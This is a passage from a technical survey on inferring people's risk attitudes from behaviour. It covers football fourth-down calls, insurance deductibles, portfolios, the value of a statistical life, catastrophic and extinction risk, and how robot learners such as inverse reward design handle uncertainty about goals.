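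A risk-neutral coach who is 65 yards from the end zone should go for it on fourth down only if the chance of success is at least 72 per cent. The coach goes for it when inches remain, because the chance is 79 per cent, and punts when almost two yards remain, because it is 55 per cent. Both decisions are right, but the records list both distances as fourth and one, and only the attempts have a success rate, which is 79 per cent. An analyst who applies that rate to the punts will conclude that each one lost the team about 0.3 points on average, when going for it would have lost about 0.7.

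Lopez found that a more aggressive strategy seemed to be worth an extra 0.35 wins per team per season when distances were rounded, but only 0.22 when they were exact. Rounding therefore accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the coaches' apparent mistake.

Differences between teams can have the same effect. A strong team may go for it where a weak one rightly punts, so the success rate describes the strong team. Daly-Grafstein, in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, found that estimates based only on actual attempts are too high when few yards remain. They are too low when many yards remain, because weaker teams more often have to try then. This bias would make coaches look more cautious than they are at short distances and hide their caution at long ones. Sandholtz and colleagues reduced the problem by adding third-down plays, which teams can't avoid as easily,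 but they still used one set of probabilities for the whole league.

Fox Sports reports that teams went for it on 42 per cent of fourth-and-one plays in 2014 and 71 per cent in 2024, while the success rate rose from 65 to 71 per cent. If coaches had seemed cautious only because they avoided the harder conversions, the success rate should have fallen as they began to attempt them. The rise suggests that coaches used to pass up many attempts that were likely to succeed, but it is not decisive, because better plays may have contributed to it.

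### Models that are too sure of themselves

The win-probability models that coaches are compared with give uncertain estimates. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, point out that a model may be fitted to 600,000 plays, but these come from only about 4,100 games, each with one result. They refitted their model to 101 resampled versions of the data and counted how often its recommendation stayed the same.

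In a 2023 game, the New England Patriots were four points behind on fourth down with three yards to gain. The model put their chance of winning at 40.8 per cent if they went for it and 39.7 per cent if they kicked a field goal, but the kick came out ahead in 44 per cent of the refitted models. A coach who kicked there might look slightly risk-averse, but the kick might just as well have been the better choice. Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, Brill and colleagues were confident in 48 per cent of the recommendations and considered 27 per cent uncertain.

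Random errors alone would not make coaches look consistently cautious, because the model would wrongly recommend kicking about as often as going for it. The errors would have to favour going for it. A research note from Wharton gives some sign of this. In a game in September 2024, a model gave a 44 per cent chance of gaining five yards, while the note's own guess was about a third. If an attempt is worthwhile above 38 per cent, the model would count a punt as a mistake, but the punt would be correct if the chance were only a third.

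Among the decisions where Brill and colleagues were confident of the right choice, coaches made that choice in 91 per cent of the cases where they should have kicked, but only 49 per cent of those where they should have gone for it. A lack of data does not easily explain this gap. An error shared by all the refitted models still could, since resampling does not correct for rounded distances or missing information about the planned play.

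### What the coach stands to lose

A coach may judge the odds correctly, be neutral about risk, and still punt more often than is good for the team, because failed fourth-down attempts attract blame that routine punts do not. Yam and Lopez, in *Quantifying the causal effects of conservative fourth down decision making*, quote the former coach Bill Cowher, who said that a failure that loses the game is "the thing a head coach has to live with, not the professor."

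Suppose the blame for a failed attempt is as bad for the coach as losing one more point. In the example at 65 yards, the coach would then need a 77 per cent chance of success to go for it, up from 72 per cent. A learner that counts only points would attribute the higher threshold to risk aversion, although the coach is maximising an average that includes the blame.

*Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* (2018) used past data to predict which college football coaches would be fired or promoted after the season. Coaches more likely to be fired went for it on fourth down less often, while those more likely to be promoted did so more often. Coaches in danger of dismissal may also have weaker teams with lower odds of converting, which could explain part of the difference. But if job security does affect these decisions, a risk attitude inferred from a coach's record may not apply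 after the coach signs a long contract. It would also be a poor guide for an owner who wants to know how much risk the team should take.

### Deductibles and claim rates

Insurance records contain the exact price of avoiding a risk and a good estimate of how likely it is, two things that most demonstrations lack. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays. If lowering it from $1,000 to $500 adds $50 to the premium, a risk-neutral customer should pay only if the chance of a claim is above 10 per cent.

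Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied more than 100,000 customers of an Israeli car insurer. They used claims to estimate how likely each customer was to have an accident, and deductible choices to estimate how risk-averse each customer was. Someone who buys a low deductible must be risk-averse enough to find it worth the price, so the purchase sets a lower bound on their risk aversion, while declining it sets an upper bound.

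Most customers were almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $100, but a minority were extremely cautious. In a working-paper version, Cohen and Einav report an average coefficient of relative risk aversion in double digits, using annual income as the measure of wealth, so the average describes few of the customers. Cohen and Einav also found that women were more risk-averse than men and that, after accounting for observable characteristics, customers differed more in risk aversion than in accident risk.

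### Curved utility or distorted probabilities

These estimates attribute all caution to the curvature of a utility function. But someone may also buy a low deductible because they give too much weight to a small probability. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) separated the two explanations in *The Nature of Risk Preferences* by using menus with at least three deductibles.

Suppose a household has a 5 per cent chance of a claim, pays a $200 premium with a $1,000 deductible, and would pay up to $50 more to lower the deductible to $500. A household with a linear utility function that treats the 5 per cent chance as 10 per cent would do this, since 0.10 × $500 = $50. So would a household that uses the true probability but has a sufficiently curved utility function. To lower the deductible again, from $500 to $250, the first household would pay up to $25 but the second only $18.61. Curvature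 makes the last dollars of a large loss hurt most, so the second household would pay less per dollar to reduce a loss that is already smaller. The first household would pay the same amount per dollar as before, because overweighting the probability raises the value of each dollar of reduction by the same factor.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied this idea to 4,170 American households that chose deductibles for collision, other car damage and home insurance. They knew the price of every deductible each household was offered, and they predicted the household's chance of a claim using more than a million yearly records for car insurance and more than a million for home insurance. The average chance was about 7 per cent for collision, 2 per cent for other car damage and 8 per cent for home insurance.

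In their model, a loss of x has a disutility of x + (r/2)x², where r measures the curvature. Their estimate of r was 0.0129 when they assumed that households used the true probabilities, and 0.00064 when they allowed for distorted probabilities. With the larger value, a household that faced no other costs would pay about $175 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing $1,000. With the smaller value, curvature alone would make it pay about $65, and the distorted probability would raise this to about $140. Most of the caution in these choices therefore comes from how households weigh probabilities. A learner that fits only a utility curve would wrongly attribute this caution to a strong dislike of large losses.

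The estimated weights also have an unusual pattern. The table compares them with three simple rules, each of which matches the estimate at a 2 per cent chance. In the loss-aversion rule, people compare each outcome with what they expected.

| True chance of a claim | Weight that households give it | CVaR at α = 0.24 | Loss aversion relative to expectations | 93.6% average, 6.4% worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
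| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

CVaR multiplies every small probability by the same factor, 1/α, so it cannot match weights that are four times the actual probability at 2 per cent but only about one and a half times at 10 per cent. Barseghyan and colleagues reject loss aversion as the only explanation for a similar reason. A mixture of the average and the worst possible cost, which is a coherent risk measure, fits these three figures closely, so the data are evidence against CVaR at a single level but not against coherent measures in general. Few households had a claim probability below 1 per cent, so we cannot tell from these data whether the extra weight persists for much rarer losses.

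Mistaken beliefs could produce the same weights, as Barseghyan and colleagues accept, because claim records show the true odds but not what households think they are. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to separate customers' risk preferences from the risks they face, using their choices from suitably varied menus and no claims data. The method does not assume that customers know the true odds.

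Individual choices are also noisy. When Barseghyan and colleagues simulated the households with and without random errors, the two versions of a household chose the same deductible only 43 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the type of cover. One household's three deductibles are therefore weak evidence of its risk aversion, even if the average pattern across thousands of households is clear.

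### Bets, options and portfolios

Betting and financial markets also have recorded prices, but studies of them disagree on whether people distort probabilities. According to Barseghyan and colleagues' survey of earlier work, a study of bets on British horse races found little evidence of distortion. A study of American races found that distorted probabilities alone explained the bets better than curved utility alone, and a study of stock-index options also found distortion. Several of these studies used market totals and treated all the participants as one person, so they cannot show how individuals differ.

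An investor's portfolio gives information about one person. Suppose an investor puts a share w of their wealth into stocks and the rest into a safe asset, and maximises

w × m − (γ/2) × w² × s²,

where m is the return they expect from stocks above the safe rate, s is the standard deviation of that return and γ is risk aversion. The best share is w = m/(γs²). A researcher who sees the share can reverse the formula. For example, if the investor holds 60 per cent in stocks, expects an extra 6 per cent a year and faces a standard deviation of 20 per cent, γ is 0.06/(0.6 × 0.04) = 2.5.

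Market records supply a reasonable estimate of s, and brokerage records supply w, but neither source contains m, the extra return the investor expects. If this investor expects an extra 3 per cent instead of 6, γ is only 1.25. Doubling both the expected extra return and the risk aversion leaves the portfolio unchanged, so a researcher can't tell from the share alone whether an investor is optimistic or willing to take risks. The researcher also needs to know the investor's total wealth. If the investor has a safe pension worth as much as the portfolio, only 30 per cent of total wealth is in stocks, and γ is 5 if the expected extra return is still 6 per cent.

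Inverse optimisation extends this calculation to many assets. Sandholtz and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Yu, Chen and Dong that infers risk preferences from financial portfolios and accounts for how asset returns vary together. Cao and colleagues describe a later system by Wang and Yu in which one algorithm infers a client's risk preference and the corresponding expected return, and another uses both to plan investments over several periods. Inferring the expected return is better than assuming that every client shares the adviser's forecast. But the formula above still applies, so the system needs other information or another assumption to determine how much of a portfolio's caution is due to pessimism.

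Spending records can provide a check on the learner's model of a client that holdings alone do not. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Cox and others that, when returns are uncertain, a utility-maximising investor's spending and investment plans must satisfy a consistency condition. If a client's records violate this condition, that is evidence that the model is wrong, whatever value of risk aversion fits the portfolio best.

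## From ordinary risks to catastrophes

Suppose a learner has watched a driver for years and found the driver indifferent between road A, which always costs 4, and road B, which costs 1 nine times in ten and 21 when there is a blockage. Nothing worse than a blockage has ever happened. The learner must now predict how much the driver would pay to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 1,000, which costs 0.001 on average. The answer could be 0.0015 or 686, depending on which model of risk attitude the learner fitted to the driver's past choices.

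### One habit, many prices

The lower figure comes from CVaR. B scores 1 + 2/α, which equals A's score of 4 when α is 2/3. A driver with this α averages over the worst two thirds of cases, which gives each outcome in that group 1.5 times its normal weight. The rare risk therefore scores 1.5 × 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.0015.

The higher figure comes from an exponential disutility, where the driver minimises the average of e^(θ × cost). A gamble is then as bad as a guaranteed cost of (1/θ) × ln E[e^(θ × cost)], the entropic risk that Chandra and colleagues used for drivers. The driver is indifferent between A and B when 0.9e^θ + 0.1e^(21θ) = e^(4θ), which gives θ ≈ 0.044. For the catastrophe, e^(1,000θ) is about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Multiplying by the probability gives 1.3 × 10¹³, whose natural logarithm is 30.2, so the equivalent guaranteed cost is 30.2/0.044, or about 686.

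The two drivers almost agree about rare blockages. To remove a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 21, the first would accept a certain cost of 0.000032 and the second 0.000035. They diverge as the cost grows, because the first driver's CVaR never weights an outcome by more than 1/α times its probability, while the second driver's exponential has no such limit. With θ at 0.044, every extra 16 units of cost doubles e^(θ × cost), which offsets a halving of the probability. One in a million is about twenty halvings, so a cost of about 314 offsets it. Beyond that point, the second driver would accept almost the whole of any further cost. To remove a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 1,000, that driver would accept a certain cost of about 686.

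Ordinary choices can distinguish these two drivers. If the chance of a blockage rises to 0.5, B is as bad as a certain cost of 16 for the first driver and 13.1 for the second. But ordinary choices do not determine how much cost a driver would accept to remove the catastrophe. Suppose a third driver's disutility follows the same exponential curve up to a cost of 21 and then continues in a straight line. This driver would accept a cost of only 0.0025 to remove the catastrophe, yet makes the same choices as the exponential driver whenever no cost exceeds 21. A learner that observes only such choices cannot tell the two apart, however many it observes.

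The table gives the prices for five drivers who are all indifferent between A and B.

| How the driver judges risk | Pays to remove a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 | Pays if the chance is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 2/3 | 0.0015 | 0.0000015 |
| Exponential up to 21, then a straight line | 0.0025 | 0.0000025 |
| Cost to the power 1.29 | 0.022 | 0.00011 |
| 17/18 average, 1/18 worst case | 56 | 56 |
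| Exponential throughout | 686 | 529 |

The fourth driver's risk measure is coherent, so coherence alone does not keep the penalty for a rare disaster low. A mixture of this kind fitted Barseghyan and colleagues' data on insurance choices better than CVaR did. It gives the worst case at least 1/18 of the weight, even if its probability is one in a billion, so the penalty depends mainly on which outcome the designer lists as the worst.

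### Rabin's theorem

The exponential driver's extreme caution is one case of a more general theorem that Matthew Rabin published in 2000. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the theorem with someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at any level of wealth. If this person maximises the average of a single concave utility function over wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum.

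We can check this in a few steps. Let r be the utility of the last $10 the person owns. Since they turn down the bet, the next $11 is worth at most r to them. They would still turn it down if they were $11 richer, so the $11 after that is worth no more than the $10 just before it, which is at most 10/11 of r. Continuing in this way, even an infinite prize is worth at most

r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

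Losing $100 means losing $10 ten times. Each $10 is worth at least r, and by the same reasoning the later ones are worth steadily more, so together they are worth at least 14r. The loss therefore outweighs any prize.

Larger bets lead to the same problem. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, a 2021 paper on whether people judge risks separately or together, uses an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050. Someone who always refuses that bet must also refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining any amount. Rabin also cites Hansson's earlier example of a person with the exponential curve who is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing. That person would take the $7 over a 38 per cent chance of any prize, however large.

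People refuse small bets but accept some large ones, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Replies to Rabin differ on which one, and each answer has different consequences for a learner.

One response is to give up expected utility. CVaR avoids this particular problem because multiplying all the stakes by ten multiplies the risk by ten. A person who minimises CVaR at α = 0.9 refuses to risk $10 for an even chance of winning $11, but will risk $100 once the prize exceeds $125. Other theories still have calibration problems. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility, though *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) notes that their result requires certain smoothness conditions. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2010), in *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision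 under Risk?*, derived a corresponding paradox for theories that reweight probabilities but leave payoffs unchanged. In those theories, certain patterns of caution across different probabilities imply implausible caution elsewhere.

Another reply concerns the risks people already carry. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) proves that, with plausible amounts of risk from investments or health, no theory can combine aversion to small bets, attention to the existing risk and a preference for options that are never worse. For example, if someone's wealth already rises and falls with the stock market, their worst years are as likely to include a win on a small independent bet as a loss. A favourable bet therefore improves the average of those years, and a person who minimised the CVaR of their total losses would take it. People who refuse must be judging the bet by itself.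 An α inferred from such refusals describes how a person treats isolated bets, whereas a catastrophe affects everything the person has.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the competing explanations in an experiment. People could refuse the $10 bet because they give an even chance of winning a weight below 10/21, or 0.476, and earlier studies have found average weights that low. To separate this from loss aversion, the researchers compared bets whose outcomes people would see as gains or losses from where they stood with bets whose outcomes were shifted by a fixed amount. They concluded that people refuse because of loss aversion relative to a reference point, and that neither curved utility nor distorted probabilities played any part.

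If that is right, a person's caution about small mixed bets may be no help in predicting their caution about catastrophes. A disaster and a payment to avoid it are both losses, so loss aversion multiplies both by the same factor and cancels out. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a person would pay about 0.02 to remove the one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000, whether their loss aversion was 2.25 or 10. That is twenty times the average loss, and it depends on the probability-weighting formula, which Tversky and Kahneman did not trust for such small probabilities.

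### What ordinary choices leave out

A learner that fits a utility curve has no data beyond the largest total it has observed. In Lazzati and Metelli's model, utility is defined only up to H, the highest return that the task allows, so the model assigns no value to anything worse than the observed range. To extend the curve, a designer has to choose its shape. An exponential curve implies that, at a loss of 1,000, one more unit adds about 10¹⁹ times as much disutility as the first unit did. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms limit how steep a curve can be, and a similar limit beyond the observed range would rule this out, but the designer would have to choose that limit too. Coherent risk measures replace the choice of shape with the axiom of positive homogeneity, which ordinary choices cannot test at a catastrophic scale.

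A learner that fits a risk envelope has a different weakness. The method of Singh and colleagues covers only the disturbances on the learner's list. Adding a catastrophe to the list is easy, but learning its weight is hard. In the earlier example, a driver picked a gap of 5.2 behind a car that might brake, and the learner inferred that the envelope contains no braking probability above 0.4. Suppose the list also includes a bridge collapse with a cost of 1,000 at any gap. A driver who thought the collapse certain would have no reason to prefer one gap to another, so a gap of 5.2 is compatible with that belief. The highest expected cost that fits the choice is then 1,000. No distribution exceeds it, so the learner can't rule any out. It therefore learns nothing about the collapse and loses the limit of 0.4 on braking.

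A learner can infer something about the driver's risk aversion only if the driver's choice changes the probability or severity of the catastrophe. Even then, people with very different attitudes to risk may behave the same way. The same problem arises, with lower stakes, for coaches who punt on every fourth down.

The last gap is in measuring how bad a person considers the catastrophe itself. A learner can infer how bad a driver considers a blockage from choices between guaranteed outcomes, but it can't observe such choices for a fatal crash. Someone who pays $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may value their life at $5 million and be neutral about risk. They may also value it at $500,000 and either give the risk ten times its proper weight or think the danger is ten times as likely as it is. The learner can infer only the product of the value, the weight and the believed probability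 from the payment.

### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

Economists have measured that product for decades, and their estimates are the best evidence from behaviour about an outcome far worse than a blockage. They divide what people pay for a small reduction in the risk of death by the size of the reduction. The result, called the value of a statistical life, is $50/0.00001, or $5 million, in the example above. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) is the largest review of such estimates, covering more than 4,000 from 277 studies in 49 countries. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, based its recommended values on about 2,400 of them, from 2009 to 2023.

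Researchers get these estimates in four main ways. Wage studies compare the pay of workers in more and less dangerous jobs, after allowing for education, experience and other differences. Consumer studies look at what people spend on helmets, fire alarms, safer cars or homes in cleaner areas. In contingent valuation surveys, people say what they would pay for a lower risk, and in choice experiments they choose repeatedly between programmes with different costs and risks. The OECD reports the following averages across countries, in 2022 US dollars.

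| Method | Average value of a statistical life | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $8.4 million | Workers may misjudge the danger of the job |
| Safety purchases | $3.5 million | Few studies, so a wide margin of error |
| Contingent valuation | $4.2 million | No real payment |
| Choice experiments | $6.5 million | No real payment |

Income has a large effect on the estimated value of a statistical life. The average estimate was $7.2 million in the United States (95 per cent confidence interval $5.4 million to $8.9 million) and $0.9 million in low- and middle-income countries. Individual studies vary far more. One survey in Kuwait gave values between $18 million and $32 million, and a survey repeated in China after eleven years gave a value 25 times higher than the first time. A study of American house prices implied values of less than $3.5 million for a 67-year-old and less than $0.7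 million for an 87-year-old.

Selective publication may matter more than any of these differences. A wage study that finds dangerous jobs paying less looks like a mistake, and its author may never publish it. The OECD cites one analysis in which correcting for this lowered the average estimate from wage studies by 70 to 80 per cent, and another in which it lowered the average estimate from surveys by 90 per cent. The OECD made no correction itself, because no guidance on valuing mortality risks recommends one. It included working papers and negative estimates to reduce the bias. If the larger corrections are right, the true values could be a fifth or a tenth of the official ones.

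Errors may also run in the other direction. Workers learn about danger mostly on the job, and people who learn odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Workers who don't notice a risk won't ask for extra pay to accept it. The OECD warns that wage studies may be unable to separate actual from perceived risk, and that they cover only working-age people and mainly accidental deaths.

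Even so, these estimates can rule out some of the drivers in the table above. Take one unit of cost as $1, so that a blockage costs $21, and suppose each driver would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Death is then as bad as losing $3.3 million for the CVaR driver, $309 for the exponential driver, and $900 for the driver who gives 1/18 of the weight to the worst case. The last two values are implausibly low, and correcting for a publication bias of 90 per cent would lower them further, because a smaller payment implies a lower value. A learner therefore should not fit an exponential curve to everyday costs and apply it to death.

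The CVaR driver and a risk-neutral driver who values life at $5 million would pay the same amount, so the payment does not show which kind of driver made it or what that driver would pay at other probabilities. Researchers can survey people about several risk reductions. Economists expect people to value a reduction three times as large almost three times as much, and this is a common test of whether respondents understood the question. In the OECD's data, the average value of life was $6.0 million in surveys that reported such a test and $3.7 million in those that did not. These tests rarely cover risk reductions larger than a few in 10,000.

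The value of a statistical life is defined as a rate for small changes in risk. At larger risks, a person's wealth limits what they can pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the official American value of about $10 million to a 1 per cent risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. He also estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. That was less than $4,000 per person, while the official value implies $30,000. The comparison is rough, because nobody offered the country a price for removing the risk and the measures removed only part of it. But it suggests that willingness to pay does not keep rising in proportion to the risk.

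### Disasters that kill many people at once

A worker who accepts a dangerous job is deciding about a risk to their own life, but most of the harm in a catastrophe falls on others. The OECD's review covers some disaster risks, such as nuclear accidents, floods and earthquakes. Cancer was the only cause of death that clearly changed the value, and the OECD recommends against adjusting for the type of risk. This is some evidence that people do not pay much more to avoid dying in a disaster than to avoid other deaths, but it does not show what they would pay to protect others from one.

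Whether the price a person puts on their own death also applies to human extinction depends on what they care about. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the two dangers in a simple model with a yearly chance m of individual death and a yearly chance M of extinction. A selfish person discounts the future at a rate of about m + M and does not distinguish between the two. A person who cares equally about all members of a family line discounts at about M if births replace deaths, because children can carry on after an individual dies but not after extinction. Wages and safety spending could in principle reveal how much the selfish person would lose from extinction, but they omit the main part of the second person's loss, and choices about dangerous jobs can't reveal its size.

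Economists who need a figure therefore calculate one from assumptions. Jones counts only people alive today and finds that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on risks from AI is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner would give up 70 per cent of yearly consumption or more to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, if the parameter for the curvature of utility is 1. At higher values, the planner would either refuse to build the dangerous technology or give up almost all consumption. These figures are useful for exploring what a set of values implies, but they contain little information about people's attitude to extinction. The sensitivity to curvature is the same problem that produced both 0.0025 and 686 for the two exponential drivers.

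Surveys are the only direct evidence of attitudes to catastrophic risk. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but thought this should become the highest priority only if the chance reached about 30 per cent. Arguments did little to change their view of its relative importance.

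These answers are hard to turn into a risk attitude. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 5 per cent chance of death would be worth $500,000 per person, which seems to justify making extinction more than one of several priorities. Participants may care less about extinction than that sum implies. They may also not fully believe their own 5 per cent figure, not expect to be alive when extinction happens, or doubt that money would help. The 30 per cent threshold combines all of these factors, much as a driver's choice of road combines cost, belief and caution. Participants also give up nothing by ranking priorities.

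*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) removed part of this confusion by asking how bad the outcome would be instead of how likely it was. Its 2,507 participants, from the British and American public and British universities, agreed that extinction needs to be prevented, but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes out humanity but lets the survivors recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit had predicted that most people would see a bigger difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction, although he thought the second difference was bigger.

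This is the closest available substitute for the missing choice between certain outcomes. It does not support a curve that keeps getting steeper as losses grow, because a steep enough curve would make the final step the worst. The answers better fit a simpler rule, in which badness is roughly proportional to the number of people who die. However, they are moral judgements about humanity, and a learner could not safely treat them as the costs that guide a person's own decisions. They also compare two enormous disasters only with each other, not with the ordinary costs on which a learner would have fitted its model.

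Behaviour in response to such risks may even mislead a learner. In *The Paradox of Doom*, a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. If the yearly chance of individual death is 1 per cent, a selfish person values a benefit fifty years away at 58 per cent of its full value when the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent, and at 37 per cent when it is 1 per cent. For someone who cares equally about all generations of a family of constant size, the figure falls from 95 to 61 per cent. After learning that the danger was greater, both people would save less and spend less on precautions with distant benefits. A learner without information about this change in their beliefs would infer that they cared little about the future.

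## Caution learned from people and caution designed in

Ordinary choices cannot determine how a system should treat catastrophes on a driver's behalf, so the system's builder has to decide at least that. The builder could also decide much more, by giving every user the same degree of caution.

There are good reasons to learn as much caution as possible from the person instead of designing it in. Two clients with the same savings should get different advice if a falling portfolio would distress one but not the other. People's caution also varies with the situation, and a rule strict enough for the worst situation can be far too cautious for the rest. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that considers only unlikely disasters and so never merges onto a busy highway.

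A designer can specify a rule for caution without examples of disaster. A system that imitates a driver copies the driver's neglect as well as their caution, and a driver who has never seen a serious crash may give crashes too little weight. If the designer writes the rule down, anyone can calculate what it implies at stakes nobody has faced, and test whether the system follows it when the stakes are smaller.

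### Unsure of the outcome or unsure of the goal

A driver who takes road A over the gamble on road B knows exactly how bad each outcome would be, but dislikes not knowing which one will happen. A learner can instead be cautious because its estimate of what the person wants is uncertain. Researchers call both kinds of caution risk aversion, although they can lead to opposite choices.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, studied caution about the goal. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. There is no lava where she tests the robot, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that maximises this function literally will drive through lava when it meets some. Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one:

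1. It considers many candidate reward functions, each a set of weights w on features such as the type of terrain.
2. It works out how a robot following Alice's written reward would behave where she tested it, and records the average features φ of that behaviour.
3. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by exp(β w·φ)/Z(w). Here β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that make all behaviour look good.
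4. It chooses a plan that avoids relying on rewards it is unsure of.

A candidate reward with a heavy penalty for lava explains Alice's written reward as well as a candidate with none, because lava never mattered in her tests. Both remain plausible, so the robot goes around the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to choose a cautious plan given the plausible candidates, such as maximising the worst reward that any of them gives. In simulated grids, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did much better than taking the written reward literally.

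Planning for the worst candidate can make a robot avoid every unfamiliar patch of floor in case it is lava. Brown and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise for learners that infer the reward from demonstrations. Their learner picks the policy π that maximises

λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ(π, R)],

where R is the unknown reward function and ψ is the policy's expected return under it. The average and the CVaR run over the plausible reward functions, not over good and bad luck. The designer chooses λ and the CVaR level, and might choose a high λ for a vacuum cleaner and a low one for a car. In small, known environments a linear program finds the best policy, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous environments with unknown dynamics. Brown and colleagues make no attempt to match the demonstrator's own attitude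 to risk, so their robot can be safer than the person it learned from.

The two kinds of caution can conflict. Suppose a learner has to choose between road B and a gravel road. It knows how the driver feels about blockages but has never seen the driver on gravel. Nothing random happens on the gravel road. The learner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the driver doesn't mind gravel, which gives the road a penalty of 1, and a 20 per cent chance that the driver hates it, which gives a penalty of 9.

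| How the learner scores each road | Road B | Gravel road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over everything | 3 | 2.6 | gravel |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 over outcomes, average over rewards | 5 | 2.6 | gravel |
| Average over outcomes, CVaR at α = 0.5 over rewards | 3 | 4.2 | B |

A learner that has copied the driver's dislike of blockages takes the gravel road, while a learner that is cautious only about the reward takes road B. Under Brown and colleagues' formula, this second learner takes B whenever λ is below 0.75. It could also ask the driver about gravel, which would remove its uncertainty about the reward, but no question would remove the chance of a blockage.

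Caution about the reward partly fills the gap that demonstrations leave, because the learner doesn't know the reward of an outcome that nobody demonstrated. But the designer still determines how cautious the learner is. If the learner also assigned a 1 per cent probability to gravel having a penalty of 1,000, the gravel road's CVaR would rise from 4.2 to about 24. Demonstrations without gravel couldn't show whether the learner should consider that possibility.

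### A preference or an error

Before a system copies someone's caution, its designer should ask whether the caution is worth copying. Under expected utility theory, people can rationally be cautious about money, through a curved utility function, but not about value itself. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The popular restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table. Nate goes to the popular restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one, which is a mistake according to expected utility theory.

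The philosopher Lara Buchak defended choices like Kate's in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble that gives utility b with probability p and a lower utility a otherwise is worth

a + r(p) × (b − a),

where r rises from 0 to 1 and expresses how much weight the person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. With r(p) = p the theory is the same as expected utility. With r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance of a better outcome gets a weight of only 0.25. If the good dinner is worth 3 to Kate, the mediocre one 1 and no dinner 0, her gamble is worth 0.75 and she is right to book. A driver with the same r and a straight-line utility finds road B as bad as a certain cost of 4.8, and takes A. CVaR corresponds to another choice of r.

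The theory also explains a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference means that 0.11 × U($1 million) is more than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second means that it is less, so no utility function fits both. With r(p) = p² and $5 million worth twice as much as $1 million, the common choice scores higher in both pairs, by 1 to 0.990 in the first and 0.020 to 0.012 in the second.

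Defenders of expected utility reply that its axioms are requirements of rationality, and that people who break them do worse in the long run. The second point has some force. A driver who minimises CVaR at α = 0.5 takes road A every morning. Over 1,000 independent mornings, the total cost of A is 4,000, while the total cost of B averages 3,000 with a standard deviation of about 190. The CVaR of B's total is only about 3,150, so the same driver would choose B if they considered all the mornings together. A system that learned from single mornings would copy a habit that adds about 1,000 to the driver's average total cost, and the driver might well want to give up that habit. But this argument works only if bad mornings average out, so it gives no reason to correct someone's caution about a disaster they would not survive.

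Kwon and colleagues called it suboptimal to stop at the yellow light when red was unlikely. But a person with r(p) = p² would pay up to about $49 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of the $500 ticket, and Buchak would not call this irrational. Whether such caution is a mistake matters for a robot that acts on someone's behalf, but not for one that only has to predict people. The robot that helped people stack cups had to predict which cup they would reach for, whether or not they were right.

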